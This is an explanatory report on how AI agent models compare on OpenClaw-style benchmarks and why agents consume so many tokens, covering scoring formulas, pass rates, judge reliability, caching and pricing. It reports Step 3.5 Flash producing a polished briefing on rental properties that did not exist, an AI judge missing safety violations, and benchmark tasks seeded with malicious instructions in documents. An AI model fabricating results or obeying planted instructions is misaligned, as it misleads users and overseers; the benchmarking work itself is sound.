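*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) gave each model three attempts at every task, to measure whether it could do the task repeatedly as well as whether it could do it at all. The tasks resemble the work people give OpenClaw, but the benchmark doesn't test OpenClaw itself, because the models ran in a separate harness modelled partly on it, with simulated services instead of real email accounts or calendars.

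An attempt receives three marks between 0 and 1. Completion measures how much of the task the model finished, robustness measures how well it recovered from failed tool calls, and safety measures whether it obeyed the rules. In the March version the marks combined as follows:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

A model that finishes 90% of a task and recovers from half of the failures scores 0.82, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. If it takes a forbidden action, such as sending a message it was told not to send, its safety score is 0, which makes the whole score 0.

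The benchmark then reports two pass rates. Pass@3 is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in three attempts, and pass^3 is the share it solves in all three. If a model has an 80% chance of success on every attempt, independently of the others, then:

- pass@3 is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%
- pass^3 is 0.8³, or 51.2%

Pass^3 matters more than Pass@3 to someone who leaves an agent running unsupervised, because one failure in five could mean a lost email or a missed appointment every day. Someone who can check the result and try again would care more about Pass@3.

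The table below shows Claw-Eval's public results on 25 March 2026, twelve days after the City News Service article. The figures for the closed models and M2.7 come from the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report*, which did not include pass@3. The last column converts pass^3 into a number of tasks.

| Model | Pass^3 (%) | Pass@3 (%) | Tasks solved all three times, of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.3 | – | 69 |
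| GPT-5.4 | 66.3 | – | 69 |
| GLM-5 | 57.7 | 70.2 | 60 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 56.7 | 70.2 | 59 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.9 | 73.1 | 55 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.9 | – | 54 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 51.0 | 69.2 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.0 | 71.2 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0 | – | 52 |

Of the four tests, this one is the most favourable to the usage ranking. Step 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 rank in the same order as in the City News Service article, and all three are slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's best models at the time. But Step 3.5 Flash solved ten fewer tasks consistently than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

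Kimi K2.5 has the highest pass@3 of the five open models with a pass@3 figure in the table, but it was less consistent than Step 3.5 Flash. It solved 21 tasks on some attempts but not others, compared with 14 for Step 3.5 Flash. Neither model matched the 80% example. Step 3.5 Flash failed 31 tasks in all three attempts, so most of its failures came from tasks it couldn't do rather than bad luck.

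The differences between the open models are too small to rank them reliably. GLM-5 beat Step 3.5 Flash by one task, and Step 3.5 Flash beat M2.5 by six. If we treat the 104 tasks as a random sample of the work people might give an agent, each pass^3 figure has a 95% margin of error of about 9 or 10 points. Average scores also varied when models repeated the same tasks. GLM-5 averaged 73.0 ± 1.6, Step 3.5 Flash 72.3 ± 0.8 and Kimi K2.5 71.6 ± 0.9, so all three ranges overlap.

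Even the ten-task gap to Claude isn't conclusive by itself, though the overlapping margins of error exaggerate the doubt because both models did the same tasks. The strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks each model solved that the other didn't. Suppose Claude solved 14 tasks that Step 3.5 Flash didn't, and Step 3.5 Flash solved 4 that Claude didn't. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. For a split of 20 and 10, the chance would be about 10%. The public table doesn't include the actual counts.

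A later, larger version of Claw-Eval changed the order of the three. In the paper, Kimi K2.5 solved 67.1% of 161 general office tasks at least once in three tries, but only 36.6% all three times. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% at least once and 70.8% all three times. The paper has no results for M2.5 or Step 3.5 Flash, but Wizwand's *Personal Assistant Agent Performance on Claw-Eval general domain 0408* (2026), which collects benchmark scores, listed M2.5 at 47.2% in May. That would put it well ahead of Kimi K2.5. Wizwand labels its scores pass@3 (solved at least once), but its scores for Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi are the paper's pass^3 scores (solved all three times). It also lists a score for GLM-5 Turbo that belongs to a different GLM model in the paper, so its M2.5 score needs some caution.

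The paper also casts doubt on PinchBench. Nemotron 3 Super had the highest average in OpenClaw Report's March list of PinchBench results, but came last of 14 models on Claw-Eval, with a pass^3 of 6.8% on the general tasks. Claw-Eval has harder tasks and a different harness, and either could have lowered the model's score. A PinchBench average doesn't show how reliable a model will be at more demanding work.

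Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, has since reached 75.2% on the general tasks.

### OpenClaw Arena

OpenClaw Arena ranks models by comparing their work on the same task. Each comparison has several steps:

1. A user submits a task and chooses two to five models.
2. Each model attempts the task in OpenClaw.
3. A judge examines the results on a fresh virtual machine. The judge is also an agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can open the files, run any code and read the record of what each model did.
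4. The judge ranks the models by performance, and separately by cost-effectiveness.
5. A statistical model combines the rankings from all comparisons into two leaderboards.

The arena doesn't average the judge's scores because they aren't comparable between tasks. Users tend to give weaker models easier tasks, and the same work may get 10 out of 10 against weak competitors but 8 against strong ones. The ranking of the models within a comparison is more reliable.

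The arena combines these orders with a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each AI model a positive number called its strength. The probability that a model comes first is its strength divided by the total strength of all the models in the comparison. The same rule then gives the probability of second place among the remaining models. If three models have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the first wins with probability 4/7, and the second then beats the third with probability 2/3. The probability of that exact order is 8/21, or 38%. The program finds the strengths that best fit the observed rankings, then repeats the calculation on random resamples of the comparisons to estimate the uncertainty.

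In spring 2026 the developer published results for 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was first on performance, followed by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model. Step 3.5 Flash was fifth. On cost-effectiveness, Step 3.5 Flash was first, MiniMax M2.7 was third and Claude Opus 4.6 was fourteenth. The developer had expected much less of Step 3.5 Flash and said other models at similar prices, such as Kimi's, didn't perform as well.

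The cost-effectiveness board depends on the judge's opinion of how much quality is worth, because there is no neutral way to calculate cost-effectiveness from the models' strengths. Suppose model A has a strength of 2 and costs $1, while model B has a strength of 3 and costs $2. Dividing strength by cost gives 2 for A and 1.5 for B, so A wins. Squaring the strengths first keeps B ahead on performance but gives 4 for A and 4.5 for B, so B wins on value too. The developer avoided choosing a formula by asking the judge to compare value directly, but the judge has to make a similar trade-off without stating it.

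The judge also made mistakes. One task was to find three rental properties near Wilton, Connecticut, with at least ten bedrooms. Step 3.5 Flash produced a polished briefing about properties that didn't exist. The judge detected this but still gave it 7 out of 10, the top result in the comparison. The developer agreed that this was a bad decision but said it was among the worst in the tens of tasks they had checked by hand.

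Ye and colleagues tested this weakness more systematically. They gave an AI judge the full record of each conversation and the grading code, then compared its findings with those of their own system, which also used fixed checks. The judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations and 15 of 118 failures to recover from errors. Giving it the services' activity logs didn't help with the safety violations. Fixed checks are better for rules with a definite answer, but a judge is still useful for assessing qualities such as how well an essay is written.

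Judges might also favour models from their own developer, which would matter for PinchBench because Claude Opus grades Claude's work there. Ye and colleagues checked for this in their dialogue tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 was both judge and simulated user. When they replaced it in those roles with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 still came first among the three models they retested. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain Claude's lead in those tasks, but nobody seems to have run the same check on PinchBench. OpenClaw Arena excludes results in which a model judged its own work. *RealClawBench* (2026), a later benchmark with 281 tasks based on real OpenClaw sessions, avoids the problem by scoring with code alone.

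### WildClawBench

The three models did worst on WildClawBench, which has the longest and most realistic tasks. Each task runs in OpenClaw with a real browser, file system and command line. A model may have to find the goals in a 45-minute football recording and cut a clip of each, arrange a meeting by email with several simulated colleagues, or write a working program for undocumented software. Other tasks contain traps, such as malicious instructions in a document. Claude Opus 4.6 took about eight and a half minutes and 26 tool calls per task.

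Claude Opus 4.6 came first of ten models, with 51.1%, on the first version of WildClawBench (2026), published in March. In May, *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 19 models, including all three from the City News Service article. The table compares those three with some of the strongest models available in March. Scores include partial credit.

| Model | All 60 tasks (%) | 34 text-only tasks (%) | 26 tasks with images, audio or video (%) | Cost per task |
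|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 47.7 | $1.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3 | 58.0 | 40.2 | $0.33 |
| GLM-5 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 30.7 | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 38.7 | 43.5 | $0.30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.8 | 36.0 | 24.0 | $0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 27.1 | 35.3 | 16.3 | $0.16 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 26.7 | 37.4 | 12.6 | $0.11 |

Kimi K2.5 tied for fifteenth place, M2.5 was seventeenth and Step 3.5 Flash was eighteenth. Only Grok 4.20 Beta, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored lower. Several of the models above them came out after March, but GLM-5, another Chinese open-weight model, was already out by then and scored nearly 12 points more than Kimi K2.5.

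Much of the difference between the three models comes from the tasks with images, audio or video. Step 3.5 Flash and M2.5 don't accept images, which put them at a disadvantage. On the text-only tasks, Step 3.5 Flash was ahead of the other two, but all three were within 2.1 points of each other, less than the value of a single task. All three were still at least 17 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on these tasks, so their trouble with images explains only part of the gap.

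The benchmark's design exaggerates the gaps between models. Ding and colleagues tried candidate tasks on a few models and kept only those on which at least two scores differed by 20 points or more. This removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for all of those models, but it also made the gaps larger than they would be on a random sample of everyday jobs. PinchBench probably understates the gaps, because so many of its tasks are easy.

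Scores also depend on the harness and settings. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro scored 40.2% in OpenClaw, 29.9% in Claude Code and 48.1% in Hermes Agent, another open-source harness. GPT-5.4 fell from 52.6% to 45.0% when the researchers raised its reasoning setting from medium to high, because it ran out of time on 15 tasks instead of 7. A gap of a few points between two models might therefore disappear under different settings. It is harder to explain the gap of more than 20 points between Claude and each of the three Chinese models this way.

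The cost figures match the models' popularity better. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 12 times as much per task as Step 3.5 Flash and scored a little less than twice as high. But GPT-5.4 scored nearly as high as Claude at a quarter of the cost, so users who wanted better results had a cheaper option than Claude.

Claude Opus 4.7 led the May results with 62.2%, and GPT-5.5 was second with 58.2%. The best score has since risen to 67.2%, according to the dataset page for *WildClawBench*.

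### A comparison from outside OpenClaw

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. It has 500 problems from 12 Python projects, and Willison pointed out that 231 of them come from the web framework Django. In a February 2026 round of tests, every model used the same simple program and a command line, so no developer could gain an advantage by designing a harness for its own model.

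MiniMax M2.5 solved 75.8% of the problems, one problem more than Claude Opus 4.6 at 75.6%. The older Claude Opus 4.5 was first with 76.8%. Kimi K2.5 solved about 71%. Willison gives 71.4% and gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), a post written by an AI model, gives 70.8%, but the three-problem difference doesn't matter here. The post also cites Anthropic research in which changing the size of the virtual machine moved SWE-bench scores by as much as 6 points.

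M2.5 thus matched Claude Opus 4.6 on well-defined programming tasks but scored about half as high on WildClawBench. M2.5's training in software environments may explain its high SWE-bench score. OpenClaw requests are often vaguer, involve several kinds of files and come without tests the agent can run to check its work. Someone who used OpenClaw mainly for programming could reasonably have chosen M2.5 for its ability as well as its price.

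### OpenClaw's own benchmark

OpenClaw had no testing ground of its own until 24 November 2026, more than eight months after City News Service used the phrase. In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc (2026) presented a benchmark based on patterns in real, anonymised conversations with AI. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that models receive its 100 tasks as short requests in realistic workspaces full of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs.

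ShellBench is much less vulnerable to lucky runs than the March tests. Goodtech's *ShellBench* (2026) reports 53,100 runs with 12 models across several harnesses, an average of about 44 runs per model on each task. No model completed more than 62.5% of the tasks. Open-source harnesses did better than Claude Code, a result that benefits the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the benchmark and maintains one of those harnesses.

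## Why does an agent use so many more tokens than a chat?

A chat user gets an answer from one request, but an agent can take dozens of steps to finish a task, and it sends the model its whole history again at every step. Most of an agent's tokens are therefore repeats of text the model has already received, and the OpenClaw ranking counts them every time.

### The agent loop

A model remembers nothing between API requests. For the model to take an earlier step into account, the program has to include a record of that step in the new request. Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to find an invoice in their email and enter the amount in a spreadsheet:

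1. OpenClaw sends the model its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's request.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for "invoice".
3. OpenClaw runs the search and appends the call and its results to the history.
4. OpenClaw sends everything again, now with the search results at the end.
5. The model asks to open one of the emails, and the cycle repeats until the job is done.

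The search results stay in the history, so the model receives them again when it opens the email, when it edits the spreadsheet and when it reports that the job is done.

By the end of a long session, the accumulated history can be far larger than anything the model writes. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined a day of traffic from three agents in commercial use. In one session, standing instructions and tool descriptions made up 99.7% of the first prompt. By step 261, history made up 84.3% of the prompt, and the model processed 166,721 tokens to write 151.

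### The formula and an example

Let P be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the prompt, and g the number that each step adds to the history, counting both the model's reply and the tool's result. The prompt has P tokens at step 1, P + g at step 2 and P + (n − 1)g at step n. Adding these up gives:

total prompt tokens over n steps = nP + g × n(n − 1)/2

The total tokens used for the fixed part grow in proportion to the number of steps, while the total for the history grows roughly with the square of that number. The following example uses invented but plausible numbers: 20 steps, a fixed part of 15,000 tokens, and 2,000 tokens added per step.

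| Step | Prompt tokens at this step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 17,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 51,000 |
| 10 | 33,000 | 240,000 |
| 20 | 53,000 | 680,000 |

The agent sends 680,000 prompt tokens, of which 300,000 come from repeating the fixed part and 380,000 from the history. If the model writes 300 tokens at each step, it produces only 6,000 completion tokens, less than 1% of the total.

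A single chat exchange might have a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, or 1,000 tokens in total. The agent's prompts alone contain 680 times as many. Chats follow the same formula because they also resend their history, but they usually have fewer turns and add less text at each one. Ten such exchanges in one chat, each with a 100-token question, would need about 32,000 prompt tokens.

Token use grows faster than the number of steps. Doubling the example from 20 steps to 40 more than triples its total, to 2.16 million tokens. Real steps also vary in size, and a long one adds more tokens the earlier it occurs. A 10,000-token web page opened at step 1 of 20 adds 190,000 tokens because it appears in the 19 prompts that follow, while the same page opened at step 19 adds 10,000.

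### What OpenClaw adds

OpenClaw has a large fixed prompt. OpenClaw's *Context*, a page of its documentation, includes a sample breakdown for one installation:

| Part of the prompt | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The user's workspace files | 5,976 |
| List of 12 skills | 546 |
| Short list of tools | 258 |
| Other instructions | 2,823 |
| Full tool descriptions | 7,997 |
| Total | 17,600 |

This is an example rather than a measurement of typical use, and its figures aren't entirely consistent, because it also lists only 14,250 tokens for the whole session. Both figures are close to the 15,000 in the worked example. The description of the browser tool alone takes about 2,450 tokens, and OpenClaw sends it even when the task doesn't involve the web.

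The workspace files hold things like the agent's personality, facts about its owner and notes on how to use particular tools. MEMORY.md holds long-term memories. OpenClaw normally includes it in every run, while the agent looks up its daily notes only when it needs them, according to OpenClaw's *Token use and costs*. The workspace files share a limit of 60,000 characters, or about 15,000 tokens. OpenClaw saves room on skills by sending only each one's name, description and location. If the model decides to use a skill, it opens the full instructions, which then become part of the history.

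The model's context length also affects how fast the history can grow. By autumn 2026, OpenClaw cut off each tool result at 32,000 characters for models with a context of at least 100,000 tokens, and at 64,000 characters for those with at least 200,000. If the same rule applied in March, Step 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 could receive results twice as long as M2.5 could, and so use more tokens on the same task.

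#### Heartbeats

OpenClaw can also use tokens when nobody has asked it to do anything. At regular intervals it starts a "heartbeat", a run in which the model checks whether anything needs the user's attention. If nothing does, the model replies with a fixed phrase, which OpenClaw discards, so the user sees nothing. The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for people who log in with a Claude subscription.

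By default, each heartbeat includes the full conversation history, which OpenClaw estimates at about 100,000 tokens per run. At 48 runs a day, that is 4.8 million tokens. About 7,000 idle installations at that rate would process 1 trillion tokens in thirty days, as much as a leading model's monthly total in March. Many installations must use less. Their histories may be shorter, and OpenClaw skips the run if the owner's heartbeat checklist exists but is empty. Users can also restrict heartbeats to certain hours or leave out the history, which reduces each run to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens.

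#### Compaction

When a conversation nears the model's maximum context length, OpenClaw replaces the older turns with a summary and keeps the recent messages unchanged, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*. After that, total token use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square.

Compaction uses tokens too, because a model has to read the long history to summarise it. Chang and colleagues recorded 3,170 compactions in a day's use of a coding agent. Each used an average of 176,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, and 99% of them shortened the context by more than 70%. Cutting a 176,000-token history by 70% saves about 123,000 tokens on each later request, so after two requests the compaction has saved more tokens than it used.

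### Prompt caching

Prompt caching lets a provider avoid processing all this repeated text from scratch. For each token in a prompt, the model calculates intermediate results that its attention mechanism uses when processing later tokens. The provider can store these results for a while. If the next request begins with the same text, the provider loads them and processes only what is new.

The beginning of the new prompt must match the old one exactly. A change anywhere forces the provider to recalculate everything after it, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code. Agents that only add text to the end therefore benefit most. In tests by Chang and colleagues, up to 99% of Claude Code's prompt tokens came from the cache, compared with 1% or less for a research agent that rearranged its prompt at every turn.

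In the worked example, 53,000 of the 680,000 prompt tokens are new, and the other 627,000 are repeats. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the ordinary input price to store new text in the cache and a tenth of the ordinary price to read it back. At those rates, the prompts would cost as much as about 129,000 tokens at the ordinary price, or 19% of what they would cost without caching.

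Caching also saves computation, but the model still has to compare each new token with all the cached ones before it, and the hardware has to read the stored results from memory. A new token therefore takes more work after a long history than after a short one.

Caches also expire. The coding agent that Chang and colleagues studied kept its cache for five minutes, but people often left a session idle for longer. In 59.4% of sessions, the provider had to process old text again at least once because the cache expired. Reprocessing accounted for an estimated 31.5% of the total cost at Opus 4.6 prices. A heartbeat every 30 minutes would miss a five-minute cache every time. OpenAI offers a minimum cache lifetime of 30 minutes for 1.25 times the ordinary input price, or 12 hours for 2.5 times.

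A user can save money by sending more tokens. OpenClaw suggests that people with a one-hour cache schedule a heartbeat every 55 minutes, so that the cache doesn't expire while they are away. Each heartbeat adds the whole history to the model's token count, but it can cost less than caching the history again.

Caching is less predictable through OpenRouter because a provider can reuse only text that it processed itself. If OpenRouter passes a request to a different provider after an error, the new provider has to process all the text itself. OpenClaw warns that the cache for DeepSeek models on OpenRouter can take a few seconds to build, so a request sent immediately afterward may not benefit from it.

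OpenRouter's ranking counts cached tokens in full. A model whose tokens are 99% cached therefore ranks equally with one that processes the same number of new tokens, although the computation and the bill are very different.

#### One developer's 15 billion tokens

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. It compares two 28-day periods of work by one developer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. In the first, the developer used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In the second, the developer used Opencode, an open-source coding agent, with GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware.

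| | Claude period | GLM period |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | 15.31 billion | 0.90 billion |
| Share of prompt tokens read from cache | 99.3% | 86.4% |
| Completion tokens | 20.2 million | 5.1 million |
| Lines of code added | 75,738 | 80,258 |
| Share of code changes that were repairs | 45.9% | 74.9% |

The Claude prompts averaged about 480,000 tokens, longer than Step 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 or M2.5 can accept. Caching cut the average input cost by 88.6%, from $5 to 57 cents per million tokens. Cached tokens were a tenth of the ordinary price, but there were so many that they still accounted for about $7,600 of the roughly $8,800 bill at Anthropic's prices.

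This developer would have had a large effect on a token ranking, since about 65 people working at the same rate would process 1 trillion tokens in 28 days. Claude would also have ranked above GLM, with 17 times as many tokens, although the developer added about the same amount of code with each.

The extra tokens don't necessarily mean Claude was wasteful, since the developer spent much less of the Claude period on repairs. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the models, because the developer also used a different agent program in each period and worked on different tasks, with a larger share of difficult ones in the Claude period.

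### Do more tokens bring more success?

A larger experiment gives better evidence because every model did the same tasks in the same harness. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 500 bug-fixing problems of SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each problem four times in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for a total of 16,000 runs.

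On average, a run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a code-reasoning problem answered in one reply. The chats and reasoning problems came from other datasets and didn't involve fixing the same bugs, so these ratios also reflect differences in the work. The increase came mainly from prompt tokens, as the formula predicts.

#### Variation between runs and problems

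The same model could use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem. Of the four runs, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Problems also differed from each other, with the highest average about 7 million tokens above the lowest.

A problem's token use was hard to predict. Experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need predicted it only weakly. Of the problems they expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. Bai and colleagues also asked the models to predict their own token use, and they did poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never higher than 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low.

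#### Variation between models

On average, Kimi K2 (an earlier model in the same series as Kimi K2.5) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Bai and colleagues found that the eight models ranked in a similar order by token use on the 230 problems they all solved and on the 100 that none of them solved, so the differences didn't arise because some models took on harder work.

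Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the unsolved problems than on the ones every model solved, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more. This is probably because the models can't reliably detect when a task is hopeless, so they keep rereading files and trying again, though some stop much sooner than others.

#### Cheap and expensive runs

To test whether extra tokens helped, Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem from cheapest to most expensive. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then stopped improving. The more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file.

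Comparing runs by the same model on the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, and it shows that a high token count is a poor sign of success. It doesn't prove that using more tokens is useless. A model that misdiagnoses a bug at the start may both use more tokens and fail, and stopping it early wouldn't fix the bug.

In comparisons between models, the ones that used more tokens generally solved more problems, but there were large exceptions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did well with few tokens, while Kimi K2 used the most and solved the fewest.

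### Can a model rise in the ranking by being inefficient?

Each extra token a model writes counts toward the total more than once, because the agent sends the model's text back to it at every later step. If a model writes 500 extra tokens at each of the 20 steps in the worked example, and they all stay in the history, it adds 10,000 completion tokens and 95,000 prompt tokens, raising the total by about 15%.

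Retrying has an even larger effect. If mistakes stretch the task from 20 steps to 30, the prompt tokens nearly double, from 680,000 to 1.32 million. The user may also have to restart the whole task. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, compared with 1.25 for one that succeeds 80% of the time. If every attempt is the same length, the less reliable model uses 60% more tokens to finish the same task.

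The evidence that this helped the three Chinese models in March is indirect. For Kimi K2.5, the evidence is that an earlier model, Kimi K2, used many tokens, including on tasks it failed. Bai and colleagues didn't test K2.5, and Moonshot AI may have changed this behaviour when training it. K2.5's agent swarm could also use many tokens, but OpenRouter wouldn't count those used by swarms on Moonshot AI's own website.

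On WildClawBench, M2.5 cost about an eighth as much per task as Claude Opus 4.6, although its price per input token was only about a seventeenth of Claude's. This could be because M2.5 used about twice as many tokens per task or because Claude benefited more from caching, and the costs alone aren't enough to tell which.

Step 3.5 Flash failed many Claw-Eval tasks in all three attempts. Whether those failures raised its token count depends on how soon it stopped working on each task, which its scores don't measure.

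American models can be inefficient too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that used the most tokens in the SWE-bench experiment, and Pegatron's developer used far more tokens with Claude than with GLM. Inefficiency may have inflated the Chinese models' totals, but it would have inflated Claude's as well, so it is unlikely to be the main reason the Chinese models came first.

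## Why did OpenClaw users choose these three models?

Low cost is the best-supported explanation, but it worked differently for each model. Step 3.5 Flash had a free version on OpenRouter in March 2026, which accounted for nearly all of the model's use there. Kimi K2.5 reached the top as a paid model that cost about a tenth as much as Claude Opus. M2.5 was cheaper than Kimi K2.5, but there is less evidence about what attracted its users. We have to infer users' reasons from prices, dates and traffic.

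### Price

On 26 March, the paid version of Step 3.5 Flash cost 10 cents per million input tokens (OpenRouter, *stepfun*, 2026). Kimi K2.5 cost 45 cents (OpenRouter, *MoonshotAI*, 2026). StormRouter, another company that routes requests between models, listed M2.5 at 29.5 cents in early April on its price page, *MiniMax*.

The table applies these prices to the example task from the previous section, which has 680,000 prompt tokens, 627,000 of them repeats. The last column shows the cost if the provider caches all the repeats and charges a tenth of the ordinary price for them.

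| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Task without caching | Task with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3.5 Flash (paid) | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.07 | $0.01 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $0.295 | $1.20 | $0.20 | $0.03 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.45 | $2.20 | $0.31 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 | $1.19 | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 | $1.36 | $0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $15 | $2.04 | $0.35 |
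| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $25 | $3.40 | $0.58 |

The prices for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from *Step 3.5 Flash*, a price comparison dated 30 March. The prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 come from *Model Roundup*, a developer's blog post from early May. Opus 4.7 came out after the sweep, but its input price matches the $5 that City News Service gave for top American models in March. The task costs exclude the 6,000 tokens the model writes, which would add 15 cents with Opus and a fifth of a cent with Step 3.5 Flash.

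With caching, Opus would cost 36 times as much as Step 3.5 Flash for the same task, compared with 50 times without it. StepFun's *Pricing Details* lists cached tokens at 2 cents per million, a fifth of the ordinary price, so the task would cost 1.8 cents on Step 3.5 Flash. Anthropic gives a bigger discount on cached tokens but charges extra to store text in the cache, so the task would cost 64 cents on Opus.

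Agents also miss the cache more often than the example assumes. For Step 3.7 Flash, a later StepFun model, OpenRouter's *StepFun* reports that 61.8% of input tokens came from the cache, which cut the average input price from 20 cents to 10.1 cents. With the same share of cached tokens, the example task would cost about 3.4 cents on Step 3.5 Flash.

Differences of this size matter most to people who leave an agent running. OpenClaw estimated that heartbeats with a full history use 4.8 million tokens a day. Without caching, those tokens would cost $24 a day with Opus, $2.16 with Kimi K2.5, $1.42 with M2.5 and $0.48 with Step 3.5 Flash. Over thirty days, the heartbeats alone would cost $720 with Opus and about $14 with Step 3.5 Flash.

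But the savings on real work can be smaller than list prices suggest. On WildClawBench, Claude Opus 4.6 cost only about 12 times as much per task as Step 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 cost only three times as much.

Price also doesn't explain the order of the three models. Kimi K2.5 was the most expensive, yet it led the monthly OpenClaw list on 11 March. An earlier version of OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* (2026) listed it at a higher price, 60 cents per million input tokens. By 2 April, OpenRouter listed it at about 38 cents. Competition between providers probably helped lower the price.

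Kimi K2.5's lower price doesn't seem to have increased its use. OpenRouter's page from 2 April shows 22.2 billion prompt tokens in a day across all programs. In the month to 11 March, OpenClaw users alone averaged more than 33 billion tokens a day with the model. This is weak evidence about price, because the April figure might cover only part of a day and users might have moved to newer models.

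In *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, Yang (2026), a professor of strategy at the business school CEIBS, calls price the driving force behind the rise of Chinese models. Yang compares DeepSeek V3.2, at 42 cents per million output tokens, with Claude Opus, at $75, a ratio of more than 170. *Model Roundup* lists Opus at $25, which would make the ratio about 60. For agents, the input price matters more than the output price.

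### Does a lower price bring more use?

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found a weak connection between price and use on OpenRouter. The study analysed about 13 months of the marketplace's records, ending in November 2025, and plotted each model's total tokens against the average price customers paid after cache discounts. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use.

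If that relationship held over a much larger range, a model at a fiftieth of Claude Opus's price would get only about 20% to 30% more use. Some models in the study are consistent with this weak link between price and use. Claude Sonnet 4 cost an average of $1.94 per million tokens and had about twice the use of a DeepSeek V3 release that cost 39 cents. IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro cost less than 4 cents and had very little use.

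OpenClaw users may still have cared about price. The study compared models of different quality, and better models usually cost more. If people like both low prices and high quality, the two effects can cancel out and leave a nearly flat line, even when both matter a lot. To measure the effect of price alone, researchers would need to compare equally good models or follow one model through a price change.

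Aubakirova and colleagues described businesses with important tasks as willing to pay high prices, and hobbyists and automated developer workflows as very sensitive to cost. Many OpenClaw users probably belonged to the second group. The ranking also excluded people who ran OpenClaw on a Claude or ChatGPT subscription, so the users it counted were more likely to be watching their token bill.

The study also suggests that a low price can raise a model's ranking without attracting new users. Once a model is cheap and fast enough, people may give it longer texts and let it make more attempts. The researchers saw signs of this but didn't test whether low prices caused it. Their data also ended in the month Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw.

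### Free tokens

Step 3.5 Flash had a free version on OpenRouter from the start. OpenRouter's *StepFun* (2026) shows that the free version processed about 2 billion prompt tokens in one day in early February. By 26 March, OpenRouter was reporting 1.57 trillion tokens for the free version and 44.8 billion for the paid one, so 97% of the model's tokens were free.

Those figures cover every program, and OpenRouter doesn't give the period, which could be a week or a month. Either way, most of the OpenClaw tokens for Step 3.5 Flash were almost certainly free. OpenClaw users put more than 1 trillion tokens through the model in the month to 11 March. Even if the 44.8 billion paid tokens were for a single week and all came from OpenClaw, four weeks at that rate would come to only about 180 billion.

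Giving away this much usage was fairly cheap for StepFun. At the paid input price, 1.57 trillion tokens would have cost customers about $157,000, compared with $7.85 million for the same number of input tokens on Claude Opus. StepFun's own cost could have been higher or lower than its price, but a company with a small, efficient model can afford to give away enough tokens to lead a usage ranking.

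StepFun's own price list linked to the free version on OpenRouter, with the invitation to "Upgrade your agent here". Anyone who used the model through that link instead of StepFun's API added to its total in the ranking. OpenRouter also limits free use by the number of requests per day, not tokens, so a 50,000-token request from an agent uses no more of the allowance than a one-line question.

#### How users found free models

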